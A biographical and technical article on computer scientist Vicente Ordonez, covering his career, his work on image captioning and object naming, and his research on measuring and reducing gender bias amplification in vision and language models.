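# Vicente Ordonez: career and research in computer vision, language and gender bias

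## Career, honours and collaborators

Vicente Ordóñez Román, who publishes as Vicente Ordonez, is an associate professor of computer science at Rice University in Houston, Texas. He works on the connection between images and language, studying how a program can name what is in a photograph, describe it in a sentence, or find the photograph that fits a description. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which he wrote with four co-authors, drew the most attention outside his field of any of his work. It showed that image-recognition models can exaggerate the gender imbalances in the pictures they learn from. In one collection, women were about two thirds of the people cooking, but their share rose to 84 per cent in the predictions of a model trained on it.

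### The field

Computer vision is the field that builds programs to recognise and describe what is in images. Traditionally, these programs give a whole picture one or more labels, draw a labelled box around each object, or, at the finest level of detail, assign every pixel to a category. In his doctoral dissertation, *Language and Perceptual Categorization in Computational Visual Recognition*, Ordóñez Román (2015) contrasted these tasks with how people put what they see into words. A person's description draws on common sense, knowledge of the world and a sense of what is worth mentioning, most of which a list of labels leaves out.

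Programs of this kind learn from a collection of labelled examples called the training set. In the simplest case, it consists of many thousands of photographs that people have labelled with the right words. During training, the program produces a label for a photograph, and an algorithm measures how far that label is from the human one and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, developers test the program on photographs from outside the training set.

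Collecting training examples is slow. Ordonez explained in Rice University's *Vicente Ordóñez joins Rice with CAREER Award* (2021) that to teach a computer a new kind of animal, researchers need a great many pictures of it, and somebody has to annotate them. The examples also contain unintended patterns. If most of the cooks in the photographs are women, a model can lower its error by linking cooking with women.

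A vision-language model takes in or produces both images and text. For example, it might write a caption for a photograph or answer written questions about a picture. Building such models takes methods from computer vision and from natural language processing, the field that deals with programs for handling human language. The two fields have separate conferences and prizes. Ordonez has published in both since he was a student. *Language and Perceptual Categorization in Computer Vision*, Carnegie Mellon University's notice for a talk he gave during his doctorate, lists venues from both fields.

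### From Ecuador to North Carolina

Ordonez earned an engineering degree at the Escuela Superior Politécnica del Litoral in Ecuador in 2008, a master's at Stony Brook University in New York State in 2013, and a doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) in 2015. These dates come from Rice University's 2024–25 faculty list.

Ordonez earned his two American degrees at different universities, two years apart, but kept the same adviser, Tamara Berg, who studies how to combine the information in words and pictures. According to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Tamara L. Berg*, she was an assistant professor at Stony Brook from 2008 to 2013 and joined the UNC computer science department in 2013, the year of Ordonez's master's degree. Alexander Berg, another of his mentors, also came to UNC that year after a period on the Stony Brook faculty, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Alexander Berg*.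 In his dissertation acknowledgements, Ordonez thanks Tamara Berg for her guidance throughout his graduate career.

She directed the dissertation, and Alexander Berg, Yejin Choi, Jan-Michael Frahm and Alexei Efros also sat on the committee. Choi was another close collaborator. She was at Stony Brook when she and Ordonez wrote a prize-winning paper together in 2013, and Ordonez credits her and Alexander Berg with helping to shape him as a researcher.

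According to the same acknowledgements, a fellowship from the investment firm Renaissance Technologies supported Ordonez's first three years of graduate study. He interned at Google and Microsoft Research and collaborated with researchers at eBay. His first Google internship, under Rodrigo Carceroni, settled him on a career in computer vision, and he writes that Carceroni has perhaps influenced that career more than any other single person. His training also drew on psychology. Greg Zelinsky let him into the Eye Cognition Lab at Stony Brook, and he names the psychologists Stephen Kosslyn and Eleanor Rosch among the people whose work influenced his own. The dissertation's title reflects that influence in its use of "perceptual categorization", a psychologist's term for the way people sort what they see into kinds.

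### Virginia and Rice

Ordonez was a visiting research fellow at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, according to *Vicente Ordonez-Roman*, a biography on the website of the National Center for Women & Information Technology. In 2016 he became an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, where he also co-directed a research group on human and machine intelligence.

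Ordonez's interests shifted at the University of Virginia. The university's page *Vicente Ordóñez Román* first lists mining large collections of images with accompanying text, along with efficient recognition models for uses such as social media and urban computing. It lists fairness and accountability in machine learning last, as a more recent involvement. His dissertation fits this order, with chapters on captions, phrases, references to objects and the naming of objects, but none on fairness. The gender-bias paper appeared only about a year after he arrived in Virginia, so the subject outsiders know him for was still nearly new to him when he made his name in it. It did not replace his earlier subject, since he and his colleagues looked for bias in the same kind of photographs, captions and labels that he had studied as a student.

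In July 2021 he moved to Rice as an associate professor, and his research group moved with him. Rice listed him at the same rank for 2024–25. The group's news page, *News and Announcements*, has entries up to September 2025, including new papers on image generation and ways of evaluating it.

### Prizes and grants

Ordonez received his first honours as a student, including the Renaissance fellowship and, in 2012, a Key Scientific Challenges Award from Yahoo. In 2013 he shared the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision, a biennial meeting held that year in Sydney. The prize is named after the British neuroscientist and psychologist David Marr, and UNC-Chapel Hill's *Ordonez, Berg, Berg Awarded Marr Prize* ranks it among the most prestigious in computer vision research. Ordonez wrote the winning paper, on predicting the everyday word for an object,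 with both Bergs, Choi, and Jia Deng of Stanford University. According to UNC-Chapel Hill's *UNC computer science faculty, graduate student receive Marr Prize*, it was the twentieth paper to win since 1987.

*Men Also Like Shopping* won the Best Long Paper Award at the 2017 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). The paper was about photographs, but it suited a language conference because the labels under study were verbs and nouns, and the method for correcting the models adapted a mathematical technique already widely used in language processing. With this award, Ordonez had shared best-paper prizes in both computer vision and language processing within four years. The group's news page lists coverage of the paper in *WIRED*, *The Times* of London, Bloomberg, the *Daily Mail* and *Glamour*.

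A third paper, Text2Scene, was one of 45 finalists for best paper at the 2019 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, which accepted 1,294 papers. It presents a system that composes scenes from written descriptions.

Grants are a different sort of recognition, since a funder pays for work that a researcher has yet to do. Three of Ordonez's have a published purpose. The University of Virginia announced two of them together:

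- The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $600,000 to Ordonez and Baishakhi Ray, a computer scientist at Columbia University, under a programme on fairness in AI that Amazon backed. Theirs was one of 11 grants. The project, "Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Generic Image Representations", was to trace where biases in vision models come from and to help people judge the risks of putting such models to use.
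- Salesforce, a business software company, made Ordonez one of six winners of its AI research grants for 2020. That project, "Addressing Biases on Generic Pretrained Models", covered text as well as images.

The word "generic" in both titles reflects how vision systems are usually built. Instead of training a system from scratch, developers usually build on a model that has already learned to turn any picture into a list of numbers summarising its content. One such model may underlie many products, so a bias in it can pass into applications whose developers never looked at the original training set. This is a good reason to study the shared model as well as the finished products.

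The third grant is an NSF CAREER Award, which goes to promising early-career faculty. It was worth nearly $500,000 over five years, and Ordonez's group announced it in June 2021, a month before the move to Texas. It funds work on teaching machines complex visual concepts through compositionality, which means building the concepts from simpler parts that can be recombined.

Companies have provided a fair share of the group's other funding. Its news page records faculty awards from Google and IBM in 2018, a research award from Facebook and gifts from eBay and Adobe in 2020, and a Google award for research on inclusion in 2022. Several of these companies build or sell image-recognition systems, so some of the money for finding faults in such systems came from the businesses that make them. Salesforce also funded the group, and its researchers published a joint paper with Ordonez's group in 2020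 on removing gender bias from the numerical representations of words. These ties are not unusual in the field and are not evidence that a sponsor influenced a result, but they are relevant to readers of the bias research.

### The authors of the 2017 paper

*Men Also Like Shopping* lists its authors as Jieyu Zhao, Tianlu Wang, Mark Yatskar, Ordonez and Kai-Wei Chang. All gave the University of Virginia as their affiliation except Yatskar, who was at the University of Washington. Yatskar had led the earlier work that produced imSitu, a dataset of images labelled with an activity and the people and things that take part in it. The group measured bias in imSitu and one other dataset, and built one of the two models they tested from the model that Yatskar and colleagues had released with imSitu.

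Chang and Ordonez, the two professors on the paper, were colleagues only briefly. *Kai-Wei Chang*, published by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), lists degrees in computer science and electrical engineering from National Taiwan University, a doctorate from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2015, a year at Microsoft Research New England, and an assistant professorship at Virginia from 2016 to 2017. Chang moved to UCLA in the year the paper came out, which is why Ordonez's group describes the work as a collaboration with UCLA. Chang is now an associate professor there and co-directs a university centre for AI technology. UCLA DataX's *Kai-Wei Chang* also lists a position as an Amazon Scholar.

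After the move, the same five people wrote together again on gender bias, in 2018 about programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to and in 2019 about image models.

Wang, a doctoral student in Ordonez's group, made bias the subject of her whole doctorate. She defended her dissertation, *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Vision and Language Models*, in June 2021, just before the group left Virginia, and joined Facebook AI Research in Menlo Park, California, as a research scientist. Fuwen Tan, who had defended a dissertation on representations of images and text that April, went to Samsung's AI centre in Cambridge.

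Paola Cascante-Bonilla studied at both universities where Ordonez has been a professor, earning a master's at Virginia in 2021 and a doctorate at Rice in 2024. She researches systems that reason by combining simpler concepts, which is also the theme of the CAREER Award. According to Stony Brook University's *Paola Cascante-Bonilla*, she is now an assistant professor in the department where Ordonez began his graduate studies.

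## How people name and describe images: the doctoral research

In *Im2Text*, Ordonez, Kulkarni and Berg (2011) aimed to caption photographs as a person would. A slide for the conference talk lists the labels sky, trees, water, building and bridge beside a sentence a person might write about the same photograph: "An old bridge over dirty green water." The sentence leaves out the sky and the trees but mentions the age of the bridge and the state of the water.

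People choose how to name and describe what they see whenever they caption a photograph, though nobody has a full set of rules for these choices. The web holds billions of captioned images, and in his dissertation Ordóñez Román argues that programs can learn from them how people see and describe things. He tried the idea on whole sentences, short phrases and single names.

### Im2Text

The captions came from Flickr, a photo-sharing website. Ordonez and colleagues ran a huge number of searches, each combining two terms for objects, attributes, actions, scenes or materials such as grass. The results were noisy, so they kept a photograph only if its caption was of a suitable length, contained at least two words from their lists of terms, and included a preposition such as "on" or "under", which often describes how visible things are arranged. This left just over a million photographs, compared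 with a thousand in an earlier collection that other researchers had used for the same task.

Im2Text captions a new photograph by finding the most similar one in the collection and copying its caption. The first version gave equal weight to two measures of similarity. One compared numerical summaries of each scene's overall character, such as how natural or rugged it looks. The other compared the pictures' colours after shrinking both to 32 by 32 pixels.

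A second version took the 100 closest matches and re-ranked them by content, using detectors for 89 kinds of object as well as for people's actions, background materials and types of scene. Because detectors of the time raised many false alarms, the researchers searched each matched photograph only for things its caption mentioned. The word "dalmatian" in a caption, for example, would trigger the dog detector.

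They scored the output with BLEU, a machine translation measure that here counted how many of the borrowed caption's words also appeared in the owner's original caption. The score rose from 0.077 with a collection of 1,000 photographs to 0.118 with a million. Re-ranking by content raised it to 0.126, but that gain was about as large as the variation between test runs, so the clearest improvement came from having more captions to borrow. All these scores are low, but two people's descriptions of the same picture score only about 0.5 against each other, because there are many good ways to describe it.

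BLEU does not measure whether a caption fits a picture, so the researchers also showed people one caption and two photographs and asked which photograph it belonged to. People chose correctly 96 per cent of the time with the owner's caption and 66.7 per cent with Im2Text's top caption, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With the best of Im2Text's top four captions, the figure was 92.7 per cent, but this is hard to interpret because guessing would score about 94 per cent if people judged the four captions separately and one correct choice was enough.

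Some of the failures were comic, such as the caption "The tower is the highest building in Hong Kong" for a flimsy wooden structure. A borrowed caption is fluent because a person wrote it, but that person was describing another picture, so any names, places and events it mentions may be wrong for the new one.

A million captions cannot cover every new photograph, so Ordonez next borrowed phrases instead of whole captions. For a picture of a dog, the program might take a noun phrase from one caption, a verb phrase from the caption of a dog in a similar pose, and a phrase about the setting from a third photograph's caption. It then searched for the combination that best balanced visual similarity against how often such word sequences occur on the web. In a direct comparison on photographs where the detectors were unusually confident, people preferred one version of this method to whole-caption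 borrowing by 71 per cent to 29. The method could still produce garbled captions, such as "Duck swimming in a lake in water in the water."

### Entry-level categories

A program that recognises objects has to choose names for them, unlike one that copies a caption along with its nouns. By 2013 recognition programs could distinguish thousands of categories, many of them learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the categories of WordNet. WordNet is a database of word meanings that arranges nouns in a tree, with general terms above specific ones. A program trained on the most specific labels might correctly label a photograph "Grampus griseus" where most people would say "dolphin".

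In *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories* (2013), which won the Marr Prize, Ordonez, Deng and colleagues asked how to turn a recognition system's answer into the word a person would use, such as "dolphin". The question came from psychology. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch described a basic level of categories, the most general level at which members still have many attributes in common. "Bird" is at this level because most birds have feathers, wings and beaks, while animals in general have much less in common. In 1984 Pierre Jolicoeur, Mark Gluck and Stephen Kosslyn added the entry-level category, the word people naturally use for an object. For a typical member the two are the same, so people call a robin a bird, but they call a penguin a penguin because it is an unusual bird.

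No fixed number of steps up the tree will therefore find the right word. The first method weighs two quantities instead. For a precise label *v*, it considers every term *w* on the path from *v* to the top of the tree, including *v* itself, and picks the one with the highest value of

φ(*w*) − λψ(*w*, *v*)

Here φ(*w*) is the logarithm of how often the term *w* occurs in a huge sample of web text, and ψ(*w*, *v*) is its distance in WordNet from the precise label *v*. The weight λ is the penalty for each step away from that label.

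The path from Grampus griseus up to animal passes through dolphin, whale, cetacean and mammal. The table shows the calculation for three of these candidates, using invented round counts and base-10 logarithms.

| Candidate | Invented count | φ | Steps up | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grampus griseus | 100,000 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| dolphin | 10 million | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
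| animal | 100 million | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 | −7 |

With no penalty, the method picks the most common word and labels everything "animal". With a heavy penalty, it always keeps the Latin name. A moderate penalty produces "dolphin". The researchers tested different values of λ and chose the one that reproduced the most names people gave.

The researchers collected those names on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of 500 ImageNet categories, eight people saw ten photographs and typed what they would call the thing shown. At least three of the eight agreed in 447 categories, and all eight gave the same name in more than 120. So people share a preferred word for most things, even when many others would be correct.

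The rule matched the human name 37 per cent of the time. Its mistakes often came from words with more than one meaning. For example, it named the whinchat, a small bird, "chat", because people so often write that word in its other sense.

The second method learns names from the Im2Text captions. Ordonez and colleagues treated each common noun in a caption as a label supplied by the photograph's owner. They ran detectors for 7,404 precise categories over the photographs, trained a separate model to predict each noun from the detectors' scores, and kept the 800 best models. To rename a category, they applied these models to 100 of its photographs and chose the noun that stood out most.

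These models can use clues that are not in WordNet. Laptops and keyboards were among the strongest clues for "desk", and a woodpecker was a clue for "tree". Relying on such clues caused errors when the surroundings varied less than the object itself, so the models renamed snorkelling "water" and the Africanized bee "flower". This method matched the human name only 21 per cent of the time.

Both percentages measure agreement with people, and people can be wrong. Most people called the rhea, a South American bird, an ostrich, and called the marmot a squirrel. A program that correctly answered "rhea" would be marked wrong. That is reasonable in a study of naming, but it means a high score is no evidence that a program can identify species correctly.

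A harder test used whole photographs. Three people wrote down any nouns they thought relevant to each picture, and each method then produced five words. Precision is the share of the method's words that people had also written, and recall is the share of the people's words that the method found. For a picture of a horse, the three people wrote ten nouns in total. The caption-trained method returned horse, pasture, field, cow and fence. Three of these were among the ten, so its precision was 60 per cent and its recall was 30 per cent.

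The comparison included two existing approaches. One output the most likely precise labels, which for the horse included "gelding" and "yearling". The other, called hedging, came from earlier work by Jia Deng and others, and moves up the tree to a safer, more general label when a program is unsure. It returned "horse", but also "perissodactyl" and "ungulate", accurate terms that nobody had written. The table gives average results in per cent for 1,000 random photographs and for another 1,000 on which the detectors were confident.

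| Method | Precision, random | Recall, random | Precision, confident | Recall, confident | Distinct words used, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise labels | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1,635 |
| Hedging | 10.2 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 705 |
| Word frequency and WordNet | 14.2 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 447 |
| Learned from captions | 19.1 | 10.0 | 24.2 | 14.3 | 207 |
| Both new methods combined | 19.9 | 10.4 | 25.1 | 14.4 | 336 |

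The combined method scored roughly twice as high as hedging, but nobody had written four out of five of the words it gave for a random photograph. People did not match one another closely either. One person's nouns, checked against those of the other two, had a precision of 35 per cent on the random photographs and 45 per cent on the others. Counting only nouns that at least two people had written lowered the combined method's precision on random photographs to 12.7 per cent and raised its recall to 22.0 per cent, since there were fewer words to find.

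The last column of the table helps explain the ranking. The caption-trained method did better than hedging while using less than a third as many different words. It gained much of its advantage by sticking to the ordinary nouns that people use repeatedly.

The journal version, *Predicting Entry-Level Categories* (Ordonez, Liu and colleagues, 2015), replaced the hand-designed image measurements with features from a neural network, a model that learns which visual patterns matter. *Learning to Name Objects* (Ordonez, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reported that this change raised the vision-based method's agreement with human names for categories from 21 to 33 per cent, while the word-frequency rule, which does not use images, stayed at 37 per cent.

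### ReferItGame

How people name a thing also depends on why they are naming it. Someone pointing out one car to a friend on a busy street will say more than "car". In 2014 Ordonez, Tamara Berg and two others, including the college student Sahar Kazemzadeh, published ReferItGame, an online game for collecting the phrases people use to pick out one object in a photograph.

The first player sees a photograph with one object outlined in red and types a phrase for it, such as "man in red shirt on horse". The second player sees the phrase and the photograph without the outline, and clicks where the object seems to be. If the click is correct, both players score and they swap roles. A correct click confirms that the phrase identified the object, so the researchers didn't need to check it separately. Im2Text had no such check, since Flickr users wrote their captions for their own reasons.

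By the time of the dissertation, players had produced 130,525 successful phrases for 96,654 objects in nearly 20,000 photographs. Almost 95 per cent of the phrases came from paid workers on Mechanical Turk, all in the United States. An open invitation on the web brought in about 4,000 phrases in three weeks from people playing for fun.

Half of the phrases contained only the object's name, with no colour, size or position. People added more detail when the photograph contained several objects of the same kind. But they often gave more detail than the listener needed, contrary to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers say no more than the purpose requires. The kind of detail depended on the object, with colour words more common for cars than for sky or rock.

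Ordóñez Román also described a program that generated such phrases. On randomly chosen objects, 36 per cent of the details it gave matched those in people's phrases, and it included 53 per cent of the details people gave. A simpler version, which used only what people usually say about that kind of object and ignored how the particular one looked, reached 28 and 43 per cent. The full program could therefore have got much of this right without using the object's appearance.

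One of those habits was that players usually called a man "man" but most often called a woman "person". A program trained on the phrases would learn to do the same. Counting phrases can establish that the habit exists, but not whether it is fair. The Im2Text captions raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists the annotators as "The Flickr users" and has nothing under its headings for social impact and bias.

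Researchers later used the same game to collect RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, which contain phrases describing objects in MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs with 80 labelled object types. Both became standard tests of whether a model can find the object a phrase describes.

Before Ordonez graduated, other groups had already begun captioning images by joining a neural network that summarises a picture to one that writes a sentence word by word. Some of them used the Im2Text captions for training or testing. Today's vision-language models name, describe and locate objects in a single system and write their own sentences, so the scores above are now of historical interest.

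## Measuring gender bias in image and text models

*Men Also Like Shopping*, by Zhao and colleagues, shows that models exaggerate the gender imbalances they learn from. For this, they needed a measure of imbalance that works on both a training set and a model's predictions.

### The bias score

For a label *o*, such as cooking, and a gender *g*, the bias score is

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σₕ *c*(*o*, *h*)

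Here *c*(*o*, *g*) is the number of times the label and the gender occur together, and the sum runs over every gender *h* in the data. The researchers used two genders, so a score of 0.5 means an even split.

They calculated the score *b* from the training set and a second score, *b*′, from the model's predictions on new images. The mean bias amplification is

(1/|*O*|) Σ [*b*′(*o*, *g*) − *b*(*o*, *g*)]

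where |*O*| is the number of labels. The sum pairs each label only with the gender it favours in training, the one whose score is above 0.5. A positive result means that, on average, the predictions lean further towards that gender than the training set does.

Women make up about 67 per cent of the cooks in the training set and 84 per cent in the predictions, so cooking adds 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17 to the sum. The paper's abstract gives the same result as 33 and 68 per cent, which are the gaps between women's and men's shares, roughly 67 − 33 in training and 84 − 16 in the predictions.

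### What the models amplified

The researchers applied the measure to two datasets, imSitu and MS-COCO. They dropped imSitu activities that people seldom perform, such as wagging, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images. The object labels in MS-COCO do not distinguish men from women, so the researchers took gender from the captions. They labeled an image by gender if any of its five captions mentioned a man or a woman, discarded images whose captions mentioned both, and kept the 66 objects that appeared with people often enough for the analysis.

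Both models were conditional random fields, which score combinations of labels instead of scoring each label separately. This helps when a picture is unclear. For example, a model can predict that a blurry object is a spatula because people use spatulas for cooking. But the same mechanism lets it predict the cook's gender from the activity.

Men dominated both datasets, with 64.6 per cent of the imSitu verbs and 86.6 per cent of the MS-COCO objects favouring them. On development images, which researchers use to check a model before the final test, the mean amplification was 0.050 for imSitu and 0.036 for MS-COCO, or 5 and 3.6 percentage points. (The paper's results table gives 0.032 for MS-COCO.)

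Mean bias amplification was higher for labels that were already heavily skewed, rising to 0.072 for verbs and 0.081 for objects where one gender had more than 70 per cent of a label's occurrences. Men were 88 per cent of the people tuning something in the training set and 100 per cent in the predictions. For serving, their share fell from 40 per cent in the training set to 12 per cent in the predictions. Amplification affected about two thirds of the objects but only 46 per cent of the verbs, so the imSitu average comes from large shifts in fewer than half of the activities.

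### Correcting the predictions

Zhao and colleagues did not retrain the models to reduce the amplification. They adjusted the predictions afterwards, in five steps:

1. Set limits for each label, 5 percentage points either side of its gender ratio in the training set. For cooking, men's share of the cooks must lie between about 28 and 38 per cent.
2. Let the model label every test image as usual, and work out the gender ratio for each label across the whole test set.
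3. Wherever a ratio breaks a limit, add a penalty in proportion to the size of the breach. If the ratio later moves back inside the limit, reduce the penalty, but never below zero.
4. Subtract the penalties from the scores of the combinations responsible, such as "cooking" with "woman", and label all the images again.
5. Repeat until every ratio is within its limits or the program has completed 100 rounds.

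This is a form of Lagrangian relaxation, a standard way to replace strict limits with adjustable penalties. The model can still label one image at a time, because the penalties account for the whole set. A penalty changes the score of a combination by the same amount in every image, so the predictions that flip are the ones where the top combination scored only slightly higher than another.

On the test images, mean amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for imSitu and from 0.040 to 0.021 for MS-COCO, reductions of 40.5 and 47.5 per cent. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 24.14 to 24.01 per cent on imSitu and from 45.40 to 45.38 per cent on MS-COCO. But 102 imSitu verbs and 16 MS-COCO objects still fell outside their limits, down from 149 and 38. In the paper's cooking example, men's share of the predicted cooks rose from 16 to only 20 per cent, when the limits required at least 28 per cent.

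The method needs a large batch of images because a gender ratio is meaningless for a single photograph. It doesn't use the true labels of the test images, but it relies on those images resembling the training set. If men did half the cooking in the new photographs, the correction would push the predictions towards the wrong ratio. The method also worked less well on labels that were already nearly balanced.

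The paper acknowledges that it treats gender as binary and relies on how annotators perceived the people pictured, and that a deployed product would need a finer analysis. It also leaves open whether other kinds of model amplify bias more or less than conditional random fields do.

### Which way the bias runs

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, the Princeton researchers Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the MS-COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released, and objected that the 2017 metric mixes two errors. Men were 70 per cent of the people pictured with keyboards in the training data and 83 per cent in the predictions. The increase could occur because the model uses the presence of a man to predict a keyboard, or because it uses the presence of a keyboard to predict that the person is a man.

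Comparing the predictions with the true labels showed that the error was in how the model predicted gender, so improving its object recognition would not have addressed the problem. The model found keyboards in too few of the images of men, but it predicted "man" for 78 per cent of the images that contained a keyboard, when the true figure was 70 per cent.

The metric can also get the direction of a bias wrong. Men are 56 per cent of the people pictured with ovens, so it classes ovens as biased towards men. But men are about 71 per cent of the people in the whole dataset, so they appear with ovens less often than expected. When the model cut men's share by a further 10 points, the metric recorded a reduction in bias.

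Wang and Russakovsky's most damaging result for the MS-COCO findings came from adjusting the confidence level at which the model chose "man". The model had predicted "man" for 75.6 per cent of images, although only 71.2 per cent showed one. When the adjustment made the two rates match, amplification on the test images fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The 2017 correction had reduced it only to 0.021. Most MS-COCO objects count as biased towards men, so predicting "man" too often raises the score for nearly all of them. Much of the reported average therefore reflected a general excess of "man" predictions rather than a learned link between men and particular objects. However, an average near zero can still conceal large shifts in opposite directions, and the reanalysis did not cover the imSitu results.

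Wang and Russakovsky replaced the single score with two. One measures how a person's actual gender changes the objects or activities that a model predicts, and the other measures how the actual objects or activities change the gender it predicts. Both account for how common each gender is overall, which fixes the oven problem. When the researchers masked the people in the images, the 2017 metric rose from 0.010 to 0.019. The two new scores showed that gender had less influence on the predicted objects, as expected with the people hidden, while objects had more influence on the predicted gender.

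They add that few applications need to predict gender, and that a model cannot make the second kind of error if it does not predict gender.

A low amplification score also doesn't show that a model is free of bias. A model that labels every image correctly has no amplification, however unequal its training set is. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, states that reducing amplification reduces bias only to the level already in the data. That may be acceptable for recognising a keyboard, where there is a right answer, but Wang and Russakovsky warn against relying on it for predicting crime, because the training labels usually come from arrest records, which may reflect unfair treatment.

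Later researchers have changed the baseline as well as the formula. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) compares predictions with the true labels of the same test images, so it doesn't need to assume that test and training data are alike. It also gives more weight to rare groups. For image generators, *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses labour statistics as the baseline. Compared with US figures, the generator Gen-4 exaggerated the gender imbalance in occupations by about 44 per cent, while Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan reduced it. These scores measure how a model's output differs from the labour market, so they can't show whether the model exaggerated imbalances in its training data. Outside image research, *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapts the directional measure to check whether automated marking widens the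 gap between students who are learning English and native speakers.

### Why balanced data was not enough

If imbalance in the training set causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of men and women for every label. The five researchers who wrote the 2017 paper tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at a computer vision conference in 2019. They measured leakage because the 2017 metric counts only labels that favour one gender in training, and a balanced dataset has none.

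Ordonez and his colleagues trained a separate program, called an attacker, to predict the gender of the person in an image from only the image's labels, such as "plate" and "oven". The attacker worked on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy with the true labels, called dataset leakage, was 67.7 per cent on MS-COCO and 68.3 per cent on imSitu. Model leakage is the accuracy of a second attacker that uses a model's predictions instead of the true labels.

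Comparing model leakage directly with leakage from the true labels would be unfair, because models make mistakes and mistakes obscure information. The researchers therefore corrupted the true labels at random until their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, matched that of the model's predictions. Amplification is the model leakage minus the leakage from these corrupted labels. It measures how much more the model's predictions reveal about gender than they would if the model's errors were random.

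The models in the table predicted objects or activities but not gender. Leakage is in per cent and amplification in percentage points.

| Dataset and training method | Leakage, corrupted labels | Leakage, model | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, original | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| MS-COCO, balanced | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| MS-COCO, adversarial | 60.35 | 64.92 | 4.57 | 52.54 |
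| imSitu, original | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| imSitu, adversarial | 56.02 | 62.65 | 6.63 | 37.85 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' predictions still revealed a good deal, and amplification stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled things in the pictures, which researchers cannot balance. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but that children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

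The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The attackers given labels received a yes or no for each one, while those given a model's output received graded scores. Graded scores hold more information, so this difference may account for part of the measured amplification. It matters less for comparisons between models, because the researchers tested them all in the same way.

Their own remedy was adversarial training. While the main model learns to recognise objects, a second network, the critic, tries to guess gender from the main model's internal representation of the image. The main model's training objective is

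task error − λ × critic's error

so the model improves by recognising objects correctly and also by making the critic fail. The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. This cut amplification by more than half on MS-COCO and by about two thirds on imSitu, at a cost of 1.2 and 2.3 points of F1. Blacking out the people in MS-COCO images with rectangles gave a similar reduction, to 5.29, but cost almost 12 points, since the rectangles also hid the objects that people were holding. Adversarial training on balanced data brought amplification down to 2.51 on MS-COCO and 4.64 on imSitu, though with the lower accuracy that comes from a smaller training set.

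The researchers also applied the new test to their 2017 correction. On an MS-COCO model that predicted gender along with objects, the correction left amplification slightly higher, at 13.15 points instead of 12.85, while adversarial training reduced it to 4.81. The correction had brought the gender ratios closer to those in the training set, but the predictions revealed just as much about gender as before.

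*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still uses leakage because it detects indirect clues to gender that remain after balancing. Its main weakness is that it does not measure the direction of bias, so it cannot separate the two errors in the keyboard example. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combined the two ideas by training attackers to guess labels from gender and gender from labels. On a balanced version of imSitu, the 2017 and 2021 metrics gave exactly zero for all nine models tested. The new measure ranked the models in the same order as a separate test of how strongly gender affected their predictions.

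It gives only a total for each direction, so it cannot produce a figure for a single pairing such as women and cooking. Tokas and colleagues also show that choosing a metric means choosing what counts as bias. If a company hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female ones, the 2021 metric shows no bias because both rates are 25 per cent. Their own metric does show bias because the numbers of men and women differ, and they recommend the 2021 metric for such cases.

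Bias in captions may also lie in words that are not on any list of labels. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, selected human-written captions in which men and women appeared equally often with a bed, a frisbee or an umbrella, but with different verbs. Label-based metrics detected no bias even when the verbs were split 45 to 5. Their own measure, which uses the whole caption with the gender words hidden, rose steadily as the split widened.

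### Pronouns and word embeddings

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of how programs interpret pronouns, with 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In one example, a physician hires a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients"; a matching sentence uses "she", and the pronoun refers to the physician in both. Three quite different programs scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher when the right answer fitted the stereotype. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text and using less biased word data almost closed the gap in the two programs the researchers could retrain. They note that the test can prove that a program is biased, but a program that passes may still be biased.

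Some of the bias comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a program. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied ELMo, which represents the same word differently in different sentences. A program using ELMo had a gap of 29.6 points on the harder WinoBias sentences, and training on gender-swapped text cut it to 1.0. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied older embeddings, in which a word's numbers never change. An existing method removes the part of these embeddings that separates pairs such as "he" and "she", but word frequency distorts that part. Removing a component linked to frequency before applying the method reduced the gap from 29.0 points to 7.7, compared with 19.7 for the existing method alone.

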